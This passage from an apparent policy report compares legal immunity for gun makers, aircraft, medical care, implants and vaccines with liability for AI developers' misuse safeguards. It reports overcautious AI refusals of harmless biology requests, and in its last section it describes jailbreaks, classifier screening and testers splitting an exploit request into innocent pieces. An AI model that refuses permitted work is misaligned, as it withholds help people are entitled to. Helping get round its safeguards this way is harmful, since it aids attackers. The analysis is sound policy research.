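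The Act's exception for negligent entrustment works against careless shops. In 2009 an 18-year-old, too young to buy a handgun from a dealer, shot two Milwaukee police officers with a pistol that another man had bought for him at Badger Guns. A jury awarded the officers nearly $6m, and the parties settled instead of going through appeals, according to the New York State Bar Association. The exception is much less useful against manufacturers, because it covers only suits against a "seller", which the Act defines as an importer, a dealer or an ammunition seller.

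Under the defect exception, if a "volitional act that constituted a criminal offense" caused the gun to fire, that act counts as the sole proximate cause of the harm, even if the crime was foreseeable. So if a thief shoots somebody with a stolen pistol that a cheap fingerprint lock would have disabled, the victim cannot sue the maker for leaving out the lock.

The limit can apply even to accidental shootings. In *Adames v. Sheahan* (2009), a 13-year-old removed the magazine from his father's Beretta, believed the gun was unloaded, and killed his friend with the round left in the chamber. The friend's parents sued, arguing that the pistol should have had a device to stop it firing without a magazine. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the Act barred the claim because the boy had pulled the trigger deliberately and his recklessness was a crime. Smith & Wesson had promised in 2000 to offer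 such a device to customers who wanted it.

### How dealers and makers behaved

The best evidence on behaviour comes from before the Act and concerns dealers. In the late 1990s undercover police in Chicago, Detroit and Gary, Indiana, caught shops making illegal sales, and the cities sued suspect dealers. *Effects of undercover police stings of gun dealers on the supply* (Webster, Bulzacchelli and colleagues, 2006) examined guns that police had recovered from crimes within a year of their retail sale, a short interval that suggests the buyer may have been a trafficker. The study used an interrupted time series, which tests whether a trend changes when an event happens, and also looked at comparison cities.

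In Chicago, the flow of new guns to criminals fell abruptly by 46.4 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 30.5 to 58.6 percent). It fell gradually in Detroit and did not change significantly in Gary. The comparison cities had no change that coincided with the stings in Chicago and Detroit.

Dealers evidently can reduce the number of guns reaching criminals, but lawsuits were only one reason to do so. Webster (2003) noted in an earlier conference paper that ATF also investigated the Chicago dealers and that several faced prosecution. A separate Johns Hopkins document credits stings, prosecutions and publicity with a 62 percent fall in new crime guns from Illinois dealers. A dealer may fear prison or the loss of a licence much more than damages. The Act would still allow many such suits, because its exception for violations of sales law covers dealers who knowingly make illegal sales.

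In 1999 an earlier shop at Badger Guns' address in Milwaukee stopped selling small, cheap handguns after reports identified it as a leading source of crime guns. The flow of new trafficked guns to the city's criminals then fell by 44 percent. The shop had not lost a lawsuit, and publicity alone may have persuaded it to stop. But the city suits had begun the year before, and the shop may have wanted to avoid one.

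Manufacturers' record on safety features is discouraging both before and after 2005. Loaded-chamber indicators and devices that stop a pistol firing without its magazine are old inventions, yet most pistols of the 1990s lacked them. Manufacturers could still be sued then, but they usually won. The Act may therefore have relieved them of only a small share of the cost of harm, a share too small to justify spending on many safeguards even before 2005.

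Two other explanations for the slow progress have little to do with the Act. One is the lack of federal safety regulation. In 1972 Congress created a commission to set safety standards for consumer products but left guns out of its authority, which the Center for American Progress still wants changed. No federal agency can therefore require a chamber indicator or order the recall of a dangerous pistol, as the commission can for household appliances. California does regulate pistol design, and in 2013 it also began requiring technology that stamps identifying marks on cartridges. Makers then stopped introducing new semi-automatic models there for about a decade and kept selling older ones the state had already approved.

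The other explanation is consumer resistance. New Jersey passed a law in 2002 that would eventually have required dealers there to sell only smart handguns, once such a gun was on the market anywhere in the country. That gave gun owners in other states a reason to keep smart guns out of shops. When a Maryland dealer planned to sell one in 2014, he received death threats and backed down. New Jersey softened the law in 2019.

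Smith & Wesson kept working on a smart gun for a time, mostly with public money. Its annual report, *Form 10-KSB* (2003), reports that handguns brought in about 82 percent of its $98.5m in sales in the year to April 2003, so the 2 percent promised in the agreement would have come to about $1.6m. The firearms business spent about $1.3m on research of all kinds that year, and federal grants for smart guns repaid about $900,000. The company could still be sued for misuse then, so the later immunity does not explain the shortfall.

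Research on gun policy is thin. In RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023), the project's leader, Andrew Morral, said there were no studies, or only inconclusive ones, for "a surprisingly large number" of policy effects, though he added that this did not mean the policies were ineffective. RAND (2026) has since completed a decade of this work with a final update, but there still seems to be no good estimate of how the 2005 Act changed gun makers' spending on safer designs or their choice of dealers. Measuring this would be hard because the Act took effect everywhere at once, only a year after the federal ban on assault weapons expired.

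### Ways around the shield

Claimants have made the most progress through the exception for knowing violations. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut with a Bushmaster rifle. In *Soto v. Bushmaster*, victims' families argued that selling such a rifle to civilians at all was negligent entrustment, but the courts rejected that argument. The families also argued that the advertising had promoted the rifle for attacking people, in breach of Connecticut's unfair trade practices law.

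The Connecticut Supreme Court allowed the advertising claim in 2019, by four votes to three. It treated the trade practices law as one "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns, although the law covers businesses of every kind. The families settled for $73m in February 2022. Insurers paid, because Bushmaster's owner, Remington, had gone bankrupt and sold its businesses. The settlement came too late to change Remington's conduct, but it gave other makers and their insurers a reason to review their advertising. Everytown Law's *Firearms Litigation* (2026), a manual for claimants' lawyers, says that claimants "can and do win cases" against the industry.

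Some states have passed laws designed to fit the exception. Giffords, a gun control group, counts ten states with firearm industry accountability laws. New York's 2021 law forbids gun companies from knowingly endangering the public through unreasonable conduct and requires them to use reasonable controls to prevent illegal sales. A company that knowingly breaks such a law can lose its federal protection, so the Act's immunity in these states in effect depends on conditions the states have set.

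The industry is fighting these laws in court. In June 2026 the Supreme Court rejected its challenge to New York's law, KTRH reported in *Supreme Court Rejects Challenge To New York Firearms Liability Law* (2026). In September a federal appeals court allowed a challenge to New Jersey's law to proceed, according to Turley (2026), in *Lock and [Re-]Loaded*, who believes that federal law preempts the state law. The scope of the federal immunity is also in dispute. In October a judge ruled that it does not cover magazines, according to Knighton (2026), in *Judge Rules Magazines Not Covered Under PLCAA*. A draft bill, the U.S. Senate's *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act* (2026), would broaden the immunity and, like the original Act, have courts dismiss pending cases.

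Mexico tried to use the exception without a special state law. It sued seven American makers and a distributor, alleging that they had helped dealers illegally sell guns to traffickers who supplied drug cartels. It said the makers knew which dealers were responsible and kept supplying them. On June 5, 2025, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the Act barred the suit (SCOTUSblog's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*).

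Justice Elena Kagan wrote that aiding and abetting requires conscious and "culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". The law firm Weil's *Supreme Court Rejects Mexico's Effort to Hold American Gun Manufacturers Liable* (2025) explains that a merchant does not aid a crime merely by knowing that some customers will misuse its goods. Failing to cut off suspect dealers therefore did not amount to aiding and abetting, so the ruling gives gun makers little reason to supervise dealers.

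The decision left the other routes open. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* emphasises that the Court did not give manufacturers complete protection. According to the Federalist Society, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote separately that Mexico had not identified any statutory violation. A claimant who relies on a specific state accountability law can meet that objection more easily.

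### The industry's case for the Act

The industry mainly argues that makers should not pay for crimes that other people commit with a lawful product that works properly. Smith & Wesson's lawyer in the Mexico case, Noel Francisco, also stressed that guns are "constitutionally protected" and that millions of Americans buy them, the ABA Journal reported. Congress stated in the Act's findings that federal, state and local laws already regulate guns heavily, and that cities were using the courts to make rules that legislatures had declined to pass. The agreement with Smith & Wesson supports that last complaint, because the government used the threat of lawsuits to obtain a code for gun dealers that Congress had never enacted.

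The NRA's *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2010) says that the suits were meant to bankrupt the industry. Bankruptcy was a real danger because gun makers were small compared with the claims. Chicago alone sought $433m from its defendants, more than four times Smith & Wesson's annual sales in 2003. Even a company that expects to win may not survive the cost of defending 30 cases.

Those arguments justify some protection, but not necessarily immunity for every maker. A maker has no influence over a stranger who steals one of its pistols, but it chooses which wholesalers and shops to supply, and trace data can show which of them sell an unusually large number of crime guns. Congress could have protected makers that monitored their dealers and left the others exposed to negligence claims.

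### Where the comparison with AI fails

The Act's findings and purposes refer to products that functioned "as designed and intended", a phrase that is harder to apply to AI models than to guns. A pistol fired in a robbery has still worked as designed. But developers train their models to refuse to help criminals, so a model that helps someone plan a shooting has arguably malfunctioned. If a version of the Act for AI treated the user's crime as the sole proximate cause of the harm, it would remove that argument and would probably defeat the design claim in the Florida State University case.

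Even with immunity, AI developers might face more commercial pressure to be careful than gun makers did, because their customers also differ. Many gun buyers saw Smith & Wesson's safeguards as an attack on their rights and stopped buying from the company. Some AI users dislike refusals, but business customers such as banks may prefer a careful developer.

The most important difference is how much control the maker has after the sale. Americans privately own between 265 million and 393 million guns, according to RAND's 2023 figures, and gun makers cannot see how anyone uses them, disable a pistol when its owner starts threatening people, or add a lock to one they sold in 1995. A developer that runs its own AI model can cut off a user at once and improve the safeguards for everyone overnight. The NRA's description of criminals as "totally beyond their control" does not fit such a developer,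 and immunity would weaken its incentive to use controls that gun makers never had. Open-weight models are the closest AI equivalent to guns that have already been sold.

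## Aircraft, medical care, implants and vaccines: measured effects of removing liability

Economists have studied changes in liability more closely in some other industries than in gun making. Congress and the states have protected makers of small aircraft, doctors and hospitals, suppliers of implant materials, and vaccine companies. Most of the injuries in these industries were accidents, so the studies are only indirect evidence about deliberate misuse, but they help show who becomes more or less careful when victims can no longer sue.

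### Strict product liability and the insurance shortages of the 1980s

Until the 1960s, an American injured by a faulty product usually had to prove that the maker had been careless, or rely on a warranty. In 1963 the California Supreme Court ruled for William Greenman, whose home workshop tool had thrown a piece of wood at his forehead, and held that a maker is strictly liable when a defect in its product injures somebody. The second Restatement of Torts adopted a similar rule in 1965 as section 402A. Drews's *Strict producer liability and safety in the general aviation industry* treats that section as the basis of the move away from negligence. Most states followed over the next decade or so. Supporters argued that a maker can usually reduce a danger more cheaply than its customers can, and can spread the cost of the remaining accidents among all its buyers.

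Companies normally spread the cost of liability through insurance, but in the mid-1980s insurance became hard to get. Premiums for general liability cover roughly tripled between 1984 and 1986, and some midwives, day-care centres and towns could not find an insurer. Doctors struggled to afford or find cover in the mid-1970s, the mid-1980s and the early 2000s, according to *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (Sage and Underhill, 2020).

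One explanation for the insurance shortage is that courts exposed companies to losses that insurers could not predict. Another is that insurers had cut prices to attract premiums while interest rates were high, then raised them sharply when investment income fell. The pricing explanation accounts for why the general shortage eased within a few years, although most of the new liability rules stayed in place. The explanation based on court rulings fits products such as vaccines better, because their makers faced claims far larger than their sales.

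Legislators introduced liability shields and capped damages mainly to keep doctors practising and useful products on sale. Opponents' main argument was safety, as Sage and Underhill note of the medical reforms. The case for protecting an industry from lawsuits is weaker for AI, since they have not driven any leading developer out of the market.

### Small aircraft

By the early 1990s American companies had almost stopped making small aircraft. Annual sales fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994. Cessna and Beech left the business, and Piper went bankrupt. Planes last for decades, and a maker could face a lawsuit over any plane it had ever sold, according to Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

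The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 bars most suits against the maker of a plane with fewer than 20 seats over accidents more than 18 years after the plane's first delivery. Each replacement part has its own 18-year period. Claimants can still sue under a written warranty, or over harm to a patient on an emergency flight or to someone not aboard. The maker also loses this protection if it knowingly misled the Federal Aviation Administration about the fault that caused the harm, or hid required information about it.

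Congress therefore removed the right to sue mainly from people who had chosen to fly in an old plane, and preserved it for people on the ground harmed by a crash. Victims of AI misuse are in the same position as the people on the ground. The exception for misleading the FAA would also be harder to copy, because it relies on a regulator that certifies aircraft and requires manufacturers to report to it. A similar exception for AI would do little unless the law also specified what developers must report and to whom.

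Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the 18-year limit to measure the Act's effect on accidents. They found that an aircraft's probability of an accident fell by about 13.6 percent once its maker was no longer liable. The estimate in an earlier draft (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) was 11.2 percent.

The draft followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003. It compared planes over 18 years old with younger ones, before and after the Act, adjusting for model, age and year of manufacture. On average, about 7.4 planes in every 1,000 had an accident each year, and the Act cut that by about 0.8. A second test used only the years after 1994 to measure how the accident rate changed as planes passed 18 years old, and found almost the same fall, 11.6 percent. When Helland and Tabarrok reran the analysis as if Congress had passed the Act in 1987, the fall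 disappeared, so ageing alone is unlikely to explain it.

Owners and pilots seem to have become more careful because they could no longer recover their losses from the maker. They retired old planes sooner and flew much less at night. Their other precautions are harder to measure because the data cover only planes that had accidents, and careful pilots have fewer accidents. Helland and Tabarrok looked at accidents that investigators blamed entirely on the weather, because these should affect careful and careless pilots more evenly. In that group, the Act raised the share of planes with an inspection in the past year by 14.5 percent. Pilots also wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often.

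The breakdown by type of accident is less reliable than the total. In the draft, the whole improvement came from minor accidents, which were 12 percent of all accidents and would have had to disappear almost completely to account for it. Helland and Tabarrok thought that effect was too large. According to Marginal Revolution's summary, the published version found notable falls in both minor and major accidents that did not involve mechanical failure.

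This result concerns the owners' care, not the makers', though it is sometimes used to argue that immunity makes products safer. The manufacturers had designed these planes at least 18 years earlier, when they still expected to be liable, and could not redesign them afterwards. The study can therefore isolate the owners' response, but it cannot show whether a manufacturer without liability would spend less on its next design.

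The Act probably left most of that incentive in place. A maker is still liable for the first 18 years of a new plane's life, and damages it might owe after that have little weight in its decisions today. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a dollar payable in 18 years is worth about 42 cents now. The closest equivalent for AI would be a time limit on suits over old open-weight models, which a developer can't alter after release. Such a limit would weaken safeguards much less than immunity from the first day.

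The owners' response is also hard to transfer to misuse. A pilot who can no longer sue Cessna has a strong reason to inspect the plane, because the pilot may die in it. Immunity gives a swindler no reason to behave better, because swindlers would not have sued the developer anyway. Victims can sometimes protect themselves. For example, a bank that could not recover fraud losses from a developer might check transfers more carefully. But a pensioner who receives a convincing fraudulent letter has fewer ways to avoid harm than a pilot, who can choose not to fly at night.

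Nelson and Drews (2008) argue in *Strict Product Liability and Safety* that liability made flying more dangerous. They report that the aircraft industry's liability expenses rose by 775 percent between 1976 and 1986. They estimate that this cut sales of new aircraft by 90 percent, and that the accident rate rose by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000 because the fleet aged. Higher prices also led more people to buy home-built planes, which have more accidents. However, high interest rates and the recession of the early 1980s would have reduced demand for private planes in any case.

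If liability made the best-protected AI models expensive or very restrictive, some users could switch to open-weight models with weaker safeguards, much as some pilots switched to home-built planes. The effect depends on how much liability raises prices, and so far demand for the leading models has kept growing despite the lawsuits.

### Medical care

Active-duty members of the American military cannot sue over treatment by military doctors on a base. Their dependants can, and so can active-duty service members sent to civilian hospitals. The economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber used these differences to study the effects of full immunity. *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (National Bureau of Economic Research, 2018) summarises their results.

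Frakes and Gruber had records for nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013. They measured the gap between military and civilian hospitals for soldiers, who could sue only if treated off base, and subtracted the same gap for dependants and retirees, who could sue in either. They did this to separate the effect of immunity from other differences between the two kinds of hospital. They also looked at closures of base hospitals, which moved many soldiers to hospitals where they could sue.

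Using both methods, Frakes and Gruber found that patients who could not sue received about 5 percent less hospital care, measured by spending. These patients had 22 percent less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber found no evidence in death rates or readmissions that the patients did worse, but did not consider this conclusive. The figures may not apply to other hospitals, because military doctors are more likely to be on a salary and soldiers are healthier than most patients.

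*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that hospital safety worsened after states capped noneconomic damages. These caps limit what a patient can win for pain and suffering, but not for lost wages or medical bills. An earlier version of the study compared five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas) with 26 states that did not. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, preventable injuries in hospitals rose by 10 to 15 percent in the states with new caps. The rise was gradual, and there was no clear increase in deaths.

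Zabinski and Black counted injuries using hospital billing records, which miss many injuries. They acknowledged that some other change in the five states might have caused the increase. But the pattern was similar across the states and across different kinds of injury, which makes a coincidence less likely.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Neither found that weaker liability led to more deaths. Frakes and Gruber mostly measured how much treatment each patient received, while Zabinski and Black counted mistakes that are usually not fatal. With weaker liability, doctors could order fewer unnecessary scans while hospitals became less careful about preventing infections.

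The studies also covered different kinds of precautions. A hospital on a military base treats soldiers, who cannot sue, and their families, who can. It can skip a test for a soldier, but it can't easily have worse infection control for soldiers than for everyone else. The military study would therefore miss much of the effect of immunity on precautions that protect all patients together. A statewide cap reduces a hospital's liability for nearly all patients, so it can weaken those shared precautions. If it did, one would expect safety to decline gradually.

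AI developers take both kinds of precaution. Refusals resemble diagnostic tests, because the developer decides case by case and may refuse too often to protect itself. A monitoring team resembles infection control, because it protects the public and a developer can shrink it gradually without anyone noticing. The military study supports the worry that liability encourages unnecessary refusals. The study of caps is more relevant to what would happen to monitoring if immunity covered all users.

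Most other medical studies have found that liability has little effect on the quality of care. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies. Of the 20 that looked at deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link between deaths and the risk of liability, and five found limited evidence of one. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), a review funded by the Kentucky Hospital Association, concluded that caps on noneconomic damages generally did not harm patients and reduced spending on at least some kinds of care.

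A finding of no effect may only mean that the data were too noisy to detect one, as Courtemanche and Garuccio acknowledge. Sage and Underhill raise two further problems with the earlier review. It combined minor legal reforms with major differences in liability, which could hide a real effect. Many of its studies also measured liability by the number or cost of claims. Careless doctors attract more claims, so bad care may have caused the liability.

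Malpractice law also gives doctors little financial reason to change how they practice. According to Jotwell, only about 2 percent of negligently injured patients sue, and one in six good claims receives nothing. Insurance pays most of the rest, and a doctor's premium usually doesn't depend on their own record. Doctors therefore bore very little of the cost of the harm before any reform, so a cap on damages could not reduce their share by much.

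AI developers may respond to liability more strongly than doctors do. An insurer can spread a claim across many doctors, but it would cover only a few leading developers, each with unusual risks, so it has good reason to examine each one closely. A developer is also an organisation, like a hospital. Sage and Underhill think liability is more likely to improve care when it falls on hospitals, because most serious errors come from how a hospital organises its work rather than from one person's inattention.

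The standard of care the law sets may matter more than the size of the award. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, studied states that changed the standard expected of doctors. They found evidence that treatment improved when the standard rose, but no evidence that it got worse when the standard fell or damages were capped. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that the improvement came in areas where care had been poor. That result favours a condition that makes weak developers catch up with good ones. The study also suggests that good practice, once established, can survive a loss of liability, at least among professionals who have other reasons to care about their patients.

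### Implant materials

In the 1980s Vitek, a small company, sold jaw implants coated with a material made from Teflon. The coating broke up inside many patients and damaged the bone. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, so patients sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied the Teflon. DuPont had warned Vitek that the Teflon was not made for medical use, and it won nearly all the cases. But it spent tens of millions of dollars on them, while the Teflon in each implant cost a few cents. In 1993 DuPont announced that it would stop supplying makers of permanent implants. Silicone suppliers also cut back after lawsuits over breast implants.

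*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) compared innovation in implants with innovation in other medical devices, before and after the surge in suits against suppliers. The suits caused a large fall in implant innovation, although they targeted the implant makers' suppliers rather than the implant makers themselves. The suppliers' own patenting of new polymers did not change significantly.

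The fall in innovation did not necessarily reduce safety, since some of the lost implants might have been dangerous. Bad publicity about jaw and breast implants could also have reduced interest in the whole field. But the decline in supply is consistent with suppliers leaving to avoid lawsuits, which DuPont could do at almost no cost because implants were a tiny part of its sales.

Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. A company that supplied a material or part can have the case against it dismissed early if it did not make or sell the implant and what it supplied met the buyer's specifications. In limited circumstances, the court can bring the supplier back into the case after the trial if the supplier's negligence helped cause the harm. The implant's maker remains liable. Galasso and Luo's result shows the problem Congress wanted to solve, but it is only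 indirect evidence that the Act solved it.

An AI developer that sells access to its model is also a supplier. If a hospital software company builds a poor product on the model, the developer may know as little about that product as DuPont knew about jaw implants. The threat of lawsuits over other people's products could lead developers to refuse whole classes of customer, such as small medical or security companies. In Tsoy's model of the AI supply chain, the developer and its customer could solve this by adjusting the price. That would not have worked well for DuPont, because a small implant company could not credibly promise to cover the damages if thousands of implants failed.

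The 1998 Act is a poor precedent for immunity from misuse claims. It left another company in the supply chain responsible for the harm, which a bar on all misuse claims would not do. It also protected firms that had no control over their material after delivery, whereas a developer that runs its own model keeps some control over it. Leaving the market would also be much more expensive for AI developers than for those firms, because selling access to models is a main part of their business.

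A later paper by Galasso and Luo, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026), looked at suits against device makers themselves. Companies, including those that had not been sued, introduced fewer new products in the categories that attracted lawsuits. They did not cut back in other categories, and their patenting did not slow. So the firms seem to have kept inventing but become more cautious about what they sold. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be a longer period of limited release, which could be a sensible precaution or a needless delay.

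### Vaccines

The vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, known as DTP, often caused fever, and in the early 1980s many parents came to believe that it also caused brain damage. Later research mostly did not support that belief. According to the Supreme Court, claimants filed nine suits against DTP makers between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American makers withdrew. The third, Lederle, estimated that its possible liability was 200 times its annual sales. By 1986 it was charging about $11 a dose and setting aside about $8 of that for liability.

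Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in 1986, and its compensation scheme opened in 1988. Before suing a vaccine's maker, an injured person must apply to a federal fund, which pays without proof of fault. The money comes from a tax on each dose of 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents. The fund has paid out more than $5bn. Someone who rejects its decision can still sue the maker, but not over unavoidable side effects of a properly made vaccine sold with proper warnings.

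Vaccine makers' liability protection was one part of a larger regulatory system. The FDA, the federal drug regulator, must license each vaccine before anyone can sell it. The Act requires doctors and makers to report certain injuries, and makes the health department responsible for promoting safer vaccines. A maker that hides required information from the regulator loses some of its protection.

The vaccine supply stabilised. Lederle kept producing DTP, lawsuits fell sharply, and companies developed vaccines against several more diseases. But immunity brought few new manufacturers into the market. Most recommended childhood vaccines ran short at some point between 2000 and 2003, because so few companies made them that problems at one factory could affect the whole country.

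Safety also improved in important ways, but usually because a public body acted. The oral polio vaccine was causing eight to ten cases of paralysis a year in the United States after natural polio had disappeared there. In 1997, official advisers recommended a partial switch to an injected vaccine without that risk, and in 2000 they recommended a complete switch. RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, went on sale in 1998. Officials suspended its use in July 1999 after the national reporting system received 15 reports of bowel obstruction, and the maker withdrew it that October.

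Replacing DTP took longer. Japan had introduced a version with fewer side effects in 1981, but the FDA approved one for American infants only in 1996. Immunity may have reduced manufacturers' urgency to switch. The new vaccine also needed large trials, and its protection has turned out to fade faster, so caution about the switch was reasonable. Because the Act applied to the whole country at once, no comparison group exists to separate these explanations.

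In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act bars every claim that a maker should have designed a safer vaccine. The majority expected the regulator and the health department to encourage better designs. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, writing that the decision left "a regulatory vacuum" because nobody would make companies keep their designs up to date.

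An immunity law for AI would leave a much larger gap unless it included similar institutions. No federal agency licenses AI models as the FDA licenses vaccines. With a compensation fund, like the "net" that Haykel proposes, it would be hard to decide who should pay for which harm. A patient's record shows the maker and batch of a vaccine, but much AI misuse is untraceable. A flat tax on all developers would avoid that problem, but careful developers would pay as much as careless ones.

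### Research spending and the cost of lawsuits

Liability can encourage research as well as discourage it. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared manufacturing firms with different liability costs. Low and moderate costs were associated with more product innovation, and very high costs with less. At the average level, liability raised research spending relative to sales by an estimated 15 percent.

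This pattern helps explain the aircraft and implant cases. A firm facing moderate damages can reduce them by designing a safer product, so research is worth funding. If the possible damages are many times what the firm earns from the product, the firm may do better to stop selling it. But the study compared firms that differed in other ways and counted all research, so it cannot provide a figure for AI safeguards. It is also unclear where AI developers are on the curve, because the damages they face could be trivial or enormous.

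The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* argues that courts find novel products harder to judge than familiar ones. A new product may be safer overall but cause an unfamiliar kind of injury, and liability may then keep it off the market. For AI, this argument supports protecting a developer that tries a new safeguard which sometimes fails, but not one that ignored a safeguard its competitors already used.

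Even when liability improves safety, it may cost more than it is worth. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) notes that delivering a dollar to a victim takes, on average, more than a dollar in legal expenses. Polinsky and Shavell argue that companies already have reasons to make safe products, since customers avoid dangerous ones and regulators set standards. Victims also often have insurance that covers their losses. They therefore conclude that the case for product liability is weak for many widely sold products.

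Legal costs on that scale would not necessarily justify immunity for AI developers. In the invented example in the first section, society would be $40m better off with package B and lawsuits than with package A and immunity, even after $30m of legal expenses. But if lawsuits did not change the developer's choice of package, the legal expenses would buy no extra safety.

Goldberg and Zipursky responded in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010) that a few studies of a few products could not show that liability generally fails to improve safety. They also argued that the law serves a purpose beyond deterrence by letting an injured person hold the company responsible. Polinsky and Shavell replied that scepticism was still justified, given the costs. The two sides partly disagree about values, so better data on accidents would not fully settle the dispute. Lawsuits can also uncover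 facts that regulators and researchers can use, which is a benefit even if safety is the only goal.

Polinsky and Shavell accept that liability may be desirable where market pressure and regulation are weak. Both are weak for misuse of AI, because most victims are not the developer's customers and AI models face little advance regulation. Even by their test, then, lawsuits over misuse are among those most worth keeping.

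## Refusal training, monitoring and staged release: what pays for each

Immunity is least likely to reduce spending on safeguards that developers would pay for anyway. Customers, regulators and a developer's sales plans all create reasons to fund refusal training, monitoring and staged release, but to different degrees. Many of the published cost figures come from Anthropic, which competes partly on its reputation for safety, so other developers may respond less to the same pressures.

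### Refusal training

A developer first trains a model to predict large amounts of text, then trains it to act as an assistant. Refusal training is part of the second stage. The developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests and for answering harmless ones on the same subjects, so that it stays useful. This behavior becomes part of the model's parameters, so it adds very little to the computing cost of each answer. The developer pays staff to write policies and grade tests, and users go without help when the model refuses a request it should have answered.

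Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. In Anthropic's chat app, where it adds standing instructions on safety, the model responded harmlessly to 99.53 percent of harmful requests and refused 0.34 percent of harmless ones. Without those instructions, the figures were 94.67 percent and zero. The tests did not include the separate systems Anthropic uses to monitor live traffic.

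The difference matters because businesses that build on the model write their own standing instructions. A bank will probably write strict ones, but a fraudster who buys the same access can leave them out.

Wrong refusals are much more common in some specialised fields. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on biosecurity screening, tested three of Anthropic's models on toxin sequences and harmless biological sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8 percent of the toxins and 37.6 percent of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4 percent and 6.6 percent, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused essentially none of either. Anthropic made all three models under the same liability law, so the law alone can't explain the differences. The company may have considered some models more dangerous than others, or put more work into teaching Opus to tell the two kinds of sequence apart.

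Customers pay for refusals that protect them. A shop doesn't want its chatbot to discuss sex with a child, and parents don't want a homework helper to explain methods of suicide. Companies also want a model that ignores malicious instructions hidden in a web page, because they would be the victims if it followed them.

An honest customer gains nothing when a model refuses to write a stranger's fake bank letter, and loses a little when the model mistakes a real bank's letter for a fake one. Still, a developer with immunity would probably keep most of its refusal training, because the training costs little to run, wrong refusals in ordinary use are already below 1 percent, and a model that readily helped with fraud would embarrass the developer's business customers. Immunity would do more to weaken the case for the last few points of reliability, such as raising it from 94.67 to 99.53 percent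 for customers who write no safety instructions.

### Monitoring: screening every conversation

Users can get around refusal training by disguising a request, which is called jailbreaking. Developers therefore add classifiers, separate AI systems that check the conversation and block answers that look dangerous. Anthropic trains its classifiers on examples generated from a written list of what to allow and what to block.

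*Exstill* (2026), a paper on cheaper screening, reports that the first version of Anthropic's classifiers, from 2025, cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. It also raised computing costs by 23.7 percent and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. The rise in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*. Still, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing costs and added refusals together limited how widely the company could use the system.

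Cunningham and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, then redesigned it in three steps:

- They replaced separate checks on the request and the answer with one classifier that read both together. Testers found fewer serious jailbreaks, but the computing cost of the safeguard rose by about 50 percent.
- They put a smaller classifier in front, which passed only about a tenth of traffic to the expensive one. With other engineering improvements, this cut the cost by a factor of 5.4.
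- They added a probe, a simple test on the internal signals that the main model produces anyway while it writes. The final system cost 40 times less than the single classifier in the first step.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system requires about 1 percent more computation and refused 0.05 percent of harmless requests over a month of use.

Suppose a developer spends $1bn a year on running its models. The first version of the screening would cost it $237m a year and the final one about $10m. If the developer bears a tenth of the harm from misuse, the first version is worth buying only if it prevents more than $2.37bn of expected harm a year, while the final one need only prevent more than about $100m. Screening therefore depends less on liability as it gets cheaper. Commercial pressure probably helped lower the cost, because customers dislike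 slow models and wrong refusals regardless of whether developers are liable for misuse.

The tests behind that 1 percent figure concerned only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Broader screening interrupts far more people. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers also covered hacking and most of biology and chemistry, and they sent flagged requests to an older, weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. The company had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch. Two months later it rewrote the rules and cut biology interventions by about 85 percent in its own tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), but it still withheld the model from professional work in fields such as virology.

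Staffing is another cost. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the month before the Fable 5 launch, the company moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its hacking safeguards. OpenAI saves time and computing by using small classifiers to select which conversations a slower reasoning model should examine. *Exstill* reports that OpenAI sometimes runs that examination in the background so users don't have to wait.

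### Monitoring: investigations, bans and threat reports

A classifier that judges each conversation separately can miss a crime spread over several. Testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to help exploit known software flaws. Anthropic reports that they produced a working exploit in four sessions, each time by asking for innocent-looking pieces and using a weaker model to supply the critical steps. To catch this kind of misuse, a developer has to keep records, search them for patterns and pay investigators.

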